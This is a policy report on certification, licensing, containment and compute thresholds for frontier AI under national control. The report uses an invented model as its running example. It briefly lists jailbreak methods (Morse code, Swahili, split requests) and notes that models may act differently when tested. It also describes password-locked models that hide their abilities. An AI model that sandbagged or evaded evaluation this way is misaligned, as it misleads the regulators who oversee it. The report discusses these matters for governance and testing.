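# Certifying and containing AI models under national control

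## What do certification, containment and national control mean?

Certification of an AI model is a formal finding by an authorized body that the model or its developer meets a stated standard. Aircraft and medical devices need this kind of official approval, but most AI models do not. Proposals to require it mainly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, such as writing software, translating a contract and answering a question about chemistry. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best.

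Containment covers measures that limit what a model can reach, who can use it, or how far harm from it spreads. National control is a state's ability to decide which models companies may build, sell and use on its territory, and to enforce that decision. The three ideas depend on one another. Certification matters little if nobody can restrict the models that fail it, and restrictions do little for a country if those models can still enter from abroad.

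### The life of one model

Tern is an invented model. Its developer, Harrow, is a company in Canada that rents a data centre in Norway and sells to customers in France and Brazil. Tern goes through roughly the stages that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts.

Harrow starts by collecting and cleaning an enormous body of text and images. The next step is pre-training, in which tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months while the model learns patterns from the data. Developers measure the scale of such a run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, known as FLOP. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a set of numbers, called the model weights, that determine how strongly each part of the model's network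 acts on the next, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

Harrow next trains Tern on examples and human feedback to make it useful and to make it refuse certain requests. Refusal is a safeguard, a measure that stops or limits harmful use or behaviour. Engineers add other safeguards when they build the model into a product, such as a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents. The product is a system, and the model is one component of it. A certificate therefore has to specify whether it covers the model or the system, since the same weights may behave quite differently without the filter.

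Before any customer sees Tern, Harrow's own engineers use it to write code for three months. This is internal deployment, and outsiders usually know little about it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine it because a model can cause harm even if it never reaches the public. For example, a thief could copy the weights before launch. An approval gate is a point at which work must stop until someone gives permission. If the law required one only at public release, it would not cover internal deployment.

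Harrow also runs evaluations, which test what Tern can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards work. Some are fixed sets of tasks that yield a score. In others, a "red team" looks for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Known jailbreaks include writing the request in Morse code, asking in Swahili, and splitting a dangerous task into harmless-looking questions across separate conversations. One crowd-sourced effort, according to Bengio and colleagues, gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. A clean result is weaker evidence than it looks, because red teams with little time or access miss faults, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Harrow can set out its results in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a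 stated use.

When Harrow releases Tern, it can keep the weights on servers it controls and let customers send requests over the internet. It may give access to a few selected users first and to others later, which is called staged access. Alternatively, Harrow can publish the weights, which makes Tern an open-weight model. Anyone may then download it, and nobody can recall the copies.

Tern then keeps changing. Harrow corrects faults that users find and connects the model to a web browser. A customer trains it further on the customer's own records. A rival trains a smaller model on Tern's answers, a technique called distillation, which gives the smaller model some of Tern's abilities without using Tern's weights. When Harrow withdraws Tern, it can switch off its own service, but the rival's model and any stolen copies of Tern keep running.

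### What happens if the developer refuses?

Lawmakers and companies use words such as "registration", "audit" and "licence" loosely. In practice, these schemes differ in what happens when a developer refuses to take part or does badly.

| Instrument | What the developer does | If it refuses | If the model does badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Enters the model and basic facts about it in a government database | Usually a fine | Nothing; there is no standard to fail |
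| Transparency duty | Publishes safety plans, test results or incident reports | A fine | Bad publicity |
| Audit | Opens records, staff and systems to an outside examiner | A fine if the law requires audits; otherwise nothing | A critical report |
| Certification | Submits to examination against a stated standard | No certificate, though release stays lawful | No certificate, though release stays lawful |
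| Licensing | Asks the government for permission | Release is unlawful | Release is unlawful |

Actual proposals mix these. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national register with no licence and no mandatory safety standard, but with fines set as a share of the developer's turnover and a requirement that businesses use only registered models. Because an unregistered model would lose its customers, the register could shut out a developer that refuses to fill in the form, but not a dangerous model whose developer fills it in honestly.

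A draft bill that two members of the US Congress circulated in June 2026 combines transparency duties with audits. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the largest developers would have to publish a safety plan, disclose their risk assessments before each release and hire licensed auditors every six months. A company that broke these rules could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day, but a developer that had disclosed an alarming result could still release the model. Audits usually have this limit. According to *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), they "produce reports, not licenses", and a system can pass one and still be used unlawfully.

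Certification is a statement by an independent body that a system has met criteria fixed in advance, according to a definition quoted in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department. Where certification is voluntary, the incentive to seek it comes from buyers. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that buyers currently cannot tell a careful developer from one that only advertises care, so developers are not rewarded for being careful. It cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% expected companies with stronger responsible-AI practices to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The sample is small and covers investors, not customers, but the result fits the argument.

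Certification becomes a licence when the law requires it before release. NTIA found that some commentators, including OpenAI, strongly supported licensing high-risk models. It also recorded the main objection, that start-ups cannot absorb the cost of a licence as large established companies can. NTIA considered it impractical to require certification for every AI system.

Licensing schemes differ in what they license and in whether a developer can release a model when the government fails to respond in time. The American AI Security Act, a bill that two members of the House of Representatives introduced in November 2026, would give the National Security Agency 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine a model before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before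 release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. A framework from Representative Pramila Jayapal would license the company as well as the product. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), an AI company would need a public charter, renewable every ten years, and its high-risk systems would need separate approval before release.

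A scheme's name can be misleading. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that the US government's "voluntary" framework for frontier models is a licence in practice, because developers expect punishment if they decline. The centre is a think tank and a sharp critic of the administration, but it applies the right test, which is that a company needs permission if declining would stop it from releasing its model.

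### Three ways to contain a model

Containment can apply to the model's surroundings. Harrow may run Tern in a sandbox, a closed environment with no internet connection and few files, so that a mistake or a hostile action stays inside. These restrictions make the model less useful. For example, an agent cannot book a flight if it cannot reach a booking site. Developers can accept such limits much more easily during testing than in a commercial product.

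Other measures control who can use the model. Harrow can check customers' identities, close criminals' accounts and give biologists access to capabilities that it withholds from everyone else. Protecting the weights from theft serves the same purpose, because a thief could use the model without these restrictions. Refusals and filters are more selective, since they block some of a customer's requests and allow others. Withdrawal is the extreme case, in which nobody may use the model.

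The remaining measures are meant to limit the harm that other safeguards fail to prevent. Bengio and colleagues mention controls on the reagents needed for a biological attack, stronger protection for critical infrastructure, and systems for reporting incidents. Such measures cost the public more and the developer less. Unlike a sandbox or an identity check, they also work against a model that no authority has examined.

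### What gives a state a hold on a model?

Canada has the most direct control over Tern because Harrow is there. Canadian courts can fine the company, and the government can pass a law that lets it order the service shut down. Such an order can also affect users in other countries. In June 2026, for example, the US government took two American models offline worldwide for 18 days, as Rasser recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

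France and Brazil can make access to their markets conditional on a test or a certificate, and Harrow must then comply or give up the sales. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) traces earlier uses of this power, from the Chinese restrictions that drove out Google to the European data-protection law that other countries copied. The power presumably works best for large markets, but it works badly against an open-weight model, which may have no seller to exclude.

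Norway, where the data centre is located, could require its operator to report large training runs or to cut off a customer. The data centre in turn depends on chips, which few countries can design or make. Tanner and colleagues call such points of dependence "choke points". A government that controls one can withhold supplies from developers it cannot fine, but some supplies still get through. In their *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report a push in Congress for stricter chip export controls amid allegations that a Singapore-based data-centre company had helped restricted chips reach China. Distillation also weakens this control, because it lets a developer with modest computing power imitate a model that needed a great deal.

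Finally, governments can restrict the models they buy and use themselves. MeriTalk reports that a US bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. A purchasing rule does not restrict private users, but it does not require the foreign developer's cooperation.

None of this requires a state to own a model. Tanner and colleagues define AI sovereignty as the capacity to make independent decisions about AI, and they think almost no country can be self-sufficient across the whole chain, from minerals to applications. In their ranking, Ireland leads only in the governance layer, while France leads in models. Brazil can ban Tern without a model of its own, but it cannot make Harrow keep Tern running if Canada orders a shutdown. A government that fears losing access therefore has a reason to own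 a model or hold a copy of an open-weight one, while a government that fears a dangerous product needs laws, testers and some power over the supplier.

### Technical and societal risks

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups. Misuse means that someone deliberately uses a model to do harm, for instance to carry out a cyberattack, commit fraud or develop a biological weapon. Malfunction means that the model itself fails or behaves unexpectedly. Examples range from invented facts and faulty code to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks come from widespread use across society and the economy, and include job losses and the weakening of people's ability to think and choose for themselves. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the groups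 overlap. European law uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean large-scale harm from the most capable models, which can include a cyberattack that the report classes as misuse.

For certification, it is useful to divide the risks more simply into technical and societal ones. Technical risks include cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control and unreliability. Testers can look for the dangerous ability or behaviour in the model and check the safeguards around it. Societal risks include job loss, weakened judgement and harm to users, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. These depend on what millions of people and employers do with a model over months or years, which a test before release can hardly measure. Fraud and fake intimate images fall between the two because they are forms of misuse but do their damage through volume.

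Some societal risks are easier to trace to a particular model than others. Brundage and colleagues include addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm among the matters an auditor should examine, because these harms are connected to specific, identifiable systems. A regulator could in principle trace such a case to Tern, but could hardly trace a fall in the hiring of junior writers to it, because every model on the market may have contributed.

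### A fixed certificate and a changing model

A certificate for Tern would record that one version met one country's standard at one time. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that even a flawless test before release covers only a single moment, while users find new applications and many harms appear only in use. Brundage and colleagues write that an accurate audit finding may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. This would prevent outdated certificates from staying in force, but somebody would have to monitor the model continuously, with the developer's cooperation.

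The American AI Security Act takes the less burdensome approach of requiring a new review only after a "substantial" modification. Much depends on what counts as substantial. For example, if Harrow connects Tern to a web browser and hacking tools, it changes what the model can do without altering its weights.

Copies are a harder problem. A stolen copy of Tern has the certified weights but lacks the certified filters. The rival's distilled model has some of Tern's abilities but no certificate, and its developer may live in a country that doesn't require one.

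Even if everyone acts honestly, a Canadian certificate has no legal force in Brazil unless Brazil grants it some. Brazil could repeat the tests, probably with less access to Harrow's staff and records than Canadian officials have. Or it could accept the Canadian result under a mutual recognition agreement and rely on Canada's regulator to notice when Tern has changed.

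## How would a model be certified, step by step?

Before Brazil relies on a Canadian certificate for Tern, it needs to know what the Canadian officials examined and when. *Certified Safe* (2024), by Cole Salvador, then an undergraduate at Harvard, gives the most detailed procedure for such an examination. It proposes approval regulation, a form of licensing that is based on experiments and can cover a product's development as well as its sale. Salvador took most of the procedure from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves new types of aircraft in the United States, and some of it from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. The procedure is designed for a new US agency, but this example assumes that Canada has set one up and that Harrow wants to build Tern under its supervision.

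### From first plan to release

Before the design is settled, Harrow's engineers talk informally with the agency about which abilities they could plausibly show to be safe. Harrow then reports how much computation it plans to use. If the amount is below the proposal's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, Harrow can train without further permission, though the agency may still review a smaller project if its design is unusual.

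For a model above the threshold, Harrow applies for permission to train. The application describes the model's architecture (the layout of its network), the training data, the timetable, the planned release, the safety measures during training and the protection of every site that will hold the weights. Unusually, Harrow must also predict how well Tern will score at each checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training), with a margin of error and reasons. A board of agency officials and independent machine-learning experts checks the reasoning and inspects the sites. If the board cannot verify the forecast, it will probably refuse permission. Harrow has some incentive to be accurate, because a forecast that is too high obliges it to pay for security it doesn't need, and one that is too low can lead to a pause in training.

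The agency then watches the training run. If Tern's score at a checkpoint falls outside the forecast range, Harrow must revise its forecast for the rest of the run. The agency can demand stronger security if the new forecast is much higher, and in an extreme case it can halt training. Salvador's example of an extreme case is a model that already matches the best in the world a third of the way through training.

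Training takes months, and the two sides use the time to plan the tests. The agency takes the lead on the certification basis, a list of everything Tern must satisfy before release, and Harrow writes a plan with experiments for each item. In aviation these lists are specific. One item requires emergency lights to stay bright enough for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA also adds special conditions for unusual designs, and the Airbus A380 had 32 of them. If a checkpoint shows that Tern can navigate the internet by itself, the agency could add a special condition requiring it to respect the files that mark parts of a website as off limits to automated visitors.

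Once Tern is complete, Harrow runs the experiments and submits the results with an argument that Tern meets each requirement. Harrow has to look for the worst behaviour that users could draw out of the model with the techniques they will have. The agency gets full access to the weights. It repeats a sample of the experiments, preferably without telling Harrow which ones, and may add its own tests. It can then accept the evidence, ask for more, or conclude that Tern in its present form fails a requirement. If Tern fails, Harrow can retrain it, but must then repeat a large share of the tests. Harrow can also propose a narrower release to which the failed requirement does not apply. For example, a model that only Harrow's own staff may use could face fewer requirements on bias.

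Approval is given as a deployment card, which specifies the setting in which Harrow may offer Tern and the safeguards it must maintain. Any other deployment is illegal. The approval has no expiry date, but Harrow must keep testing Tern with the newest techniques, report accidents and near misses, and admit inspectors. If Harrow breaches these requirements, the agency can fine it or suspend or revoke the approval.

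Requiring approval before training is probably the most burdensome part of the design. Its main advantage over a single check before release is that it protects against theft during training. But a new agency would have no experience of judging forecasts, and Salvador accepts that a first version might cover release only. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests introducing the requirements gradually. Developers would at first only notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment before each run, and eventually need approval for some of them. This would give officials time to learn before they have to refuse any requests.

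### Five unsolved problems

*Certified Safe* reviews thirteen objections and calls five of them "deep", meaning that approval regulation cannot succeed without much more work on them.

Harrow could evade certification by secretly copying Tern for its engineers as soon as training ends, or by having one model certified and releasing another. Volkswagen did something similar when it fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that cut emissions only during laboratory tests. AI developers could also cheat in new ways. For example, researchers have "password-locked" models so that they imitate a less capable model until someone enters the password. Salvador suggests using hardware to check that the tested model is the one the agency saw in training, giving models identification numbers, and protecting and rewarding whistleblowers. Whistleblowing has the best record so far, since a Volkswagen employee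 defied instructions and told regulators about the devices.

The list of requirements may also be incomplete. Experts usually draw it up through threat modelling, which means listing the ways a system could cause harm. They may overlook harms that have never happened, or pairs of faults that are harmless alone but dangerous together. Salvador wants governments to start drafting requirements now, invite public comment and commission studies of new risks. Early lists should favour general principles, and regulators should add precise rules as they gain experience.

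Even with a perfect list, Harrow would have to prove that Tern meets each item, and current tests are often too unreliable for that. The proposed remedy is more research on evaluation, along with a stock of tests that the agency builds up over the years and keeps secret from developers. The threshold is also a problem, because developers need less computation each year to reach a given ability. Salvador would let the agency move the threshold and set lighter duties for less risky models.

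The remaining problem is delay. Salvador would limit it by planning tests during training and by publishing standard guidance for common requirements. He also expects regulators to get faster with practice, as the FDA did when its median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. But by the one-year measure of Brundage and colleagues, a model that waited eleven months would be close to losing its place at the frontier. In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the legal risks, Mark and Scher (2025) expect US courts to generally accept approval rules for model releases. But they think Congress would have to pass a new law to give an agency this power, and they warn that the normal rulemaking procedure may be too slow for AI.

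More money and inspectors would help reduce evasion and delay, but would help less with the list of requirements and the proof, because those depend on scientific progress that nobody can schedule.

### What aircraft, medicines and reactors contribute

AI certification can borrow the idea of a certified design from aviation. The FAA examines a type of aircraft once and then separately approves the manufacturer to build duplicates. This suits AI better than aircraft in one respect, because copies of a model's weights are exactly identical. But it suits AI much worse in other respects, because developers retrain and reconnect their models all the time, while an airliner's design stays largely the same for years. Aviation authorities can also measure safety by counting accidents. Salvador counted two deaths in US commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a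 year. For rocket launches, the FAA limits expected casualties to 0.0001 per launch, or one in 10,000 launches.

Nobody can calculate such a figure for a pandemic engineered with a model's help, or for loss of control, because neither has happened. A clean record over a few years does little to distinguish a yearly risk of one in a million from one in fifty, because either would probably produce such a record. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) adds that AI, unlike aviation software, may gain abilities that nobody foresaw and may be dangerous during development. An AI agency could therefore copy the form of the FAA's checklist, but it would lack the numbers that make the checklist trustworthy.

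Certification can borrow staged trials from drug approval. A company tests a compound in the laboratory, then in successive trials on people, and the FDA can take up to 30 days to review the plan for a trial before it starts. The final review of all the evidence takes another six to ten months. Tern would similarly be released to a few hundred users, then to several thousand, with a decision at each step. Requiring approval also changes what companies find out about their products. In 1937 an American firm sold a liquid medicine after checking only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. It contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required evidence of safety before sale. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites Amy Kapczynski, an adviser to the project, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked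 until an agency gave companies a reason to do the research. An approval requirement could do the same for AI, where large companies can often treat fines as a routine expense.

Trials work best for harms that are fairly common and that nobody is trying to cause. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, statisticians can be about 95% confident that it affects fewer than one patient in 1,000. For a model with 100 million users, that rate would still allow 100,000 cases. A terrorist with access to Tern would also search for ways to use it to kill people, which patients don't do with a medicine. Staged trials could reveal that many users become emotionally dependent on Tern, but they would provide little evidence about the one user in ten million who wants a weapon.

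Nuclear regulation adds a licence for the operator. In the United States, a company needs permission to build a reactor and separate permission to run it. Mark and Scher point to the accident-prevention features that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires, and for a frontier model they suggest isolation from outside networks and protection against the theft of weights. These duties fall on the people and sites that handle the model, so a certificate for the model alone would not cover them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey of the field, describes another idea borrowed from nuclear regulation, affirmative safety, which requires the developer to show that certain risks stay below limits set in advance. As with the aviation model, the numbers needed to do this for AI are lacking.

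A reactor also stays where it was built, while a thief can run stolen model weights anywhere without a licence. Salvador warns that approval rules may have stifled the nuclear industry, although he notes that it is unclear how much of the industry's decline they explain.

Aviation and nuclear power both provide a precedent for requiring approval before a model is trained. As *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out, a US manufacturer needs a special certificate to test-fly a new aircraft, and a company needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to build a test reactor. By that standard, a rule that leaves Harrow free to train Tern and use it internally until release is unusually lax.

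### Stricter licences or a simple register

ControlAI, a group that campaigns to prevent superintelligent AI, proposes a stricter system with three licences in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. Harrow would need the first to train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of Salvador's threshold. The Norwegian data centre would need the second if it could perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second, and would have to verify its customers' identities. At that speed, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about three years, so the rule would cover operators far too small to train a frontier model alone. Companies that build applications on Tern would need the third and would have to declare their purposes.

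The larger difference is that no developer may build certain kinds of AI, even below the thresholds. The ban covers AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, AI without a robust safety case for its dangerous capabilities, AI that escapes its designated environment, and AI that improves or develops other AI. A board could order a shutdown. ControlAI's second version, written for any country, would also let the regulator delete a developer's systems and pursue criminal charges.

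*Certified Safe* would let any model pass if its developer produces enough evidence. A ban makes sense if some abilities are so dangerous that no evidence available today should be enough to certify a model that has them, and it spares the regulator an argument over each case. But someone still has to decide what the ban covers. ControlAI offers no test for "surpassing human intelligence", and its ban on AI that develops other AI, read literally, would apply to Tern as soon as Harrow's engineers used it to write code for the next model.

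The national register that McKernon and colleagues propose is much lighter. Harrow would register Tern before release, listing its size, the computation used, the type and origin of its data, its security measures and any test results. Twice a year it would confirm or correct the entry. It could group related models into a family and keep full information only on the most capable ones. Officials would learn which models exist and whom to take to court, information an approval agency would also need. Even a small government could probably run one.

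Since these designs appeared, the US government has begun to vet some frontier models before release. In July 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the government's standards obscure and seemingly arbitrary. Permission to train, a written certification basis and ControlAI's licences are still only proposals.

### Which changes should reopen the certificate?

A year after approval, Harrow makes three changes to Tern. It trains the model further on medical cases, connects it to a tool that can order laboratory supplies, and loosens a filter on biology questions because researchers have complained about it. The three schemes would treat these changes differently.

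| Change | Aviation-style approval | ControlAI's licences | National register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further medical training | Notify the agency and repeat some tests, if the rule for safety fixes applies | Automatic approval unless capabilities rise significantly | Correct the entry at the next half-yearly check |
| Tool for ordering supplies | Illegal until the agency changes the deployment card | Review if the tool raises capabilities significantly | Correct the entry if it describes the tool |
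| Weaker biology filter | Breach of the card, with a possible fine or suspension | Probably automatic approval, since capabilities are the same | Possibly nothing to correct |

The weaker filter is the most alarming of the three, and a rule based only on capabilities would let it through. European law has a broader test for "high-risk" AI systems. A change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance with the law's requirements, or if it alters the system's intended purpose. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that the law then treats the result as a new system that needs a new assessment. Under a test like this, weakening the filter would probably count as a substantial modification.

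The European test is vague, however. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) gives the example of a model that recommended urgent care in 29.0% of cases before further training and in 10.8% afterwards. The law sets no numerical threshold, so lawyers would have to settle whether even a drop of that size is a substantial modification. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) suggests that a company might also avoid the label by altering a model's behaviour through prompts and arguing that it had not substantially modified anything, even if further training would have had the same effect.

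A better rule would build on Brundage and colleagues' proposal that a finding should lapse when its assumptions no longer hold. A change would then reopen only the requirements whose evidence it makes out of date. For the filter, Harrow would have to ask first, because the agency's finding on biological misuse assumed that the filter was in place. For stronger filters, Harrow should make the fix first and notify the agency afterwards. *Update Opacity* (2026) lists new risk controls and corrective measures among the changes that can matter for a European assessment, but making Harrow wait before repairing a fault would do harm.

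Harrow's original tests did not include the tool. The agency should require new tests of the tasks that the tool makes easier, run on the version of Tern that customers will get, with both the tool and the weaker filter. Together, the two changes pose a greater risk than either does alone, because the model could explain a dangerous procedure and also order the materials.

Further training is the hardest case, because Harrow will do it often and a full review each time would be unworkable. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) describes a useful approach from the FDA, which can approve a plan for future changes together with a medical device. Changes that follow the plan and meet its criteria need no new application, and FDA guidance recommends that the company record a change that fails and not implement it. Harrow could likewise declare in advance that it will retrain Tern on medical cases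 and name the tests that the new version must pass.

The plan would work only if the training changed what Harrow said it would change. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, measured this. In their method, the developer commits before training to a region of inputs, such as medical questions, where the model's decisions are supposed to change. It publishes a digital fingerprint of the commitment so that it cannot redraw the region later. Afterwards the old and new versions answer the same questions, and the "leakage" is the share of decisions outside the region that differ:

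leakage = P(decision changes | question lies outside the declared region)

The test needs no answer key because it only compares two versions of the model. A limit on all changes could not replace the test, because a useful update has to change some decisions. In one case, the declared region made up 8.9% of the questions and the update changed 23.7% of the decisions there, so it would have changed 2.1% of all decisions even with no leakage outside it.

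The leakage was large. With a common low-cost training method, updates for a particular subject or policy made only about 7–36% of their changes inside the declared region. One medical update changed 9.9% of the decisions outside its region. An ordinary accuracy test would have missed this, because accuracy there rose by 1.1 percentage points while many individual answers switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Usama and Qadir reduced the leakage by also training the new version to copy the old one's decisions on other questions. For updates trained this way, a few hundred to a few thousand test questions could be enough to show that leakage was no more than 5%.

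These results come mainly from multiple-choice questions, on models much smaller than Tern would be. The method failed in open-ended chat, where no update received a certificate. Even without an update, processing requests in different batches changed the substance of 11–21% of a model's responses. So for a chatbot like Tern, an advance plan could not replace testing. Harrow would have to repeat the tests for dangerous abilities and for refusals after every round of training, including rounds meant to affect only medicine. The agency should also compare each new version with the one it originally certified, since many small updates could otherwise replace most of the model without triggering a review.

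## Which models and companies should need a certificate?

Retesting every version of Tern would take many inspectors, and no agency could do the same for every model on the market. A certification law must therefore define which models or developers it covers. Existing proposals select models by the amount of computation used to train them, their measured ability or their intended use, or select developers by size.

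### Training compute

Many proposals start with training compute, because a developer can estimate it by simple multiplication:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that make up the weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Suppose Harrow trains a smaller model than Tern, with 200 billion parameters, on 10 trillion tokens. Training would then take about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is just over 10²⁵, the threshold in EU law and in ControlAI's proposal, but far below the 10²⁶ threshold in *Certified Safe*.

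The main advantage of this figure is that the developer knows it before training starts. Governments often learn what a model can do only after training or even after release, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out, and by then someone may have stolen the weights. A compute threshold also exempts small companies, which cannot afford training runs large enough to reach it.

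The law has to specify which parameters count when estimating training compute. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", in which only part of the network works on each token. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes a model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while counting all of them gives 9.3 × 10²⁵. The lower figure is the better estimate of the work done, but only the higher one exceeds the European threshold.

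Outsiders can rarely check how much compute was used to train a model, so a regulator would need the developer's own records. By mid-2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had found 33 models that it thought were over 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it could not rule out. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch infers compute from test scores, and this estimate is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For one model it gave 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, so a regulator relying on it to apply a 10²⁵ threshold would have covered the model by mistake.

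Harrow could also avoid the threshold by training on 8.3 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn warn in *Beyond FLOPs* that developers who stop training early for this reason may release more error-prone models.

### What the formula leaves out

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and the training process rewards successful attempts. The formula omits the computation this takes if Harrow counts only the tokens in the original training text. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cites estimates that training after the first stage took 10–20% of the total. That would bring Harrow's shortened run to 1.1–1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over the threshold again. The law would also have to specify whether failed runs count, and whether to include the computation that produced artificial training data.

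Even an exact count of a model's training computation would be a misleading measure of its ability, because reinforcement learning can add a lot of ability with little computation. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. Epoch thinks its training probably took less than 10²⁵ FLOP.

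Distillation also reduces the computation counted, because the new model's developer builds on a model that someone else trained. Further training of an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the original computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). If the law counts only the last developer's computation, almost none of these models will need a certificate. If it also counts all the earlier computation, a start-up that adapts a large open-weight model for dentists may need one. New York's law takes a middle course and covers models distilled from a covered model.

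A finished model can also perform better if it has more computation at the time of use. It may reason for longer, or answer a question many times and select the best answer. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10²⁴ in a model that works this way. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a combined score, in which *a* and *b* are weights:

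*a* × log(training compute) + *b* × log(compute at the time of use)

This is better in principle, but Harrow cannot know before training how long a customer in Brazil will let the model think.

Epoch's estimates show how far compute and ability have drifted apart. Its capability index combines results from many tests.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
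| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

According to Epoch AI's figures, DeepSeek-R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months later with about an eighth of the computation, and Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 within six months with less than a tenth. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover GPT-4, by far the weakest of these five models, but exempt both Chinese models. The estimate of GPT-5's computation is speculative, but even if it were off by a factor of two, Kimi K2.5 would still have used less.

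Ansari still considers compute thresholds useful as a first screen, and this seems right. A large training run is a good reason to examine a model, but a model with a small training run could still be harmful.

### Measured capability

A law could instead cover any model that shows a dangerous ability in tests, however little it cost to train. That would include distilled and adapted models. But such a law could not require permission before training, because there would be no model to test yet.

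Officials would also have to decide how capable a model must be to need a certificate. In July 2026 the British and American government testing bodies published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 would need a certificate if the rule covered any model that succeeded once, but not if it covered only models that succeed reliably. The result also depends on the testers' limit of 100 million tokens per attempt and the absence of defenders in the simulated network.

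Ball and Ramakrishnan object that such a trigger gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. A dishonest developer could also hide them, as the password-locked models in the previous section show. The best remedy is probably to require tests of every model above a fairly low compute threshold, so that a developer gains nothing by staying ignorant. Keeping the tests secret, as the US government does with its classified benchmark, makes them harder to game but leaves developers unsure whether the law covers their models.

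### Intended use

Laws based on use cover an AI system because of the decisions it helps to make. Colorado's 2024 law, for example, applies to AI that plays a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Such laws also cover models too small to reach any compute threshold, which can reject job applicants unfairly just as large models can.

Selecting models by their declared use is a poor way to find those that could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, because criminals do not declare their purposes. A developer can also call its model general-purpose and leave the sensitive uses to its customers. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some dangers, such as a tendency to deceive, arise during training, and that users can seldom detect them.

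Use-based laws can also be too broad. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments from many businesses that use AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan read it to mean that a company might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. A court might well have rejected that reading, but a small company would have had to take the risk or pay a lawyer.

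### Regulating the company

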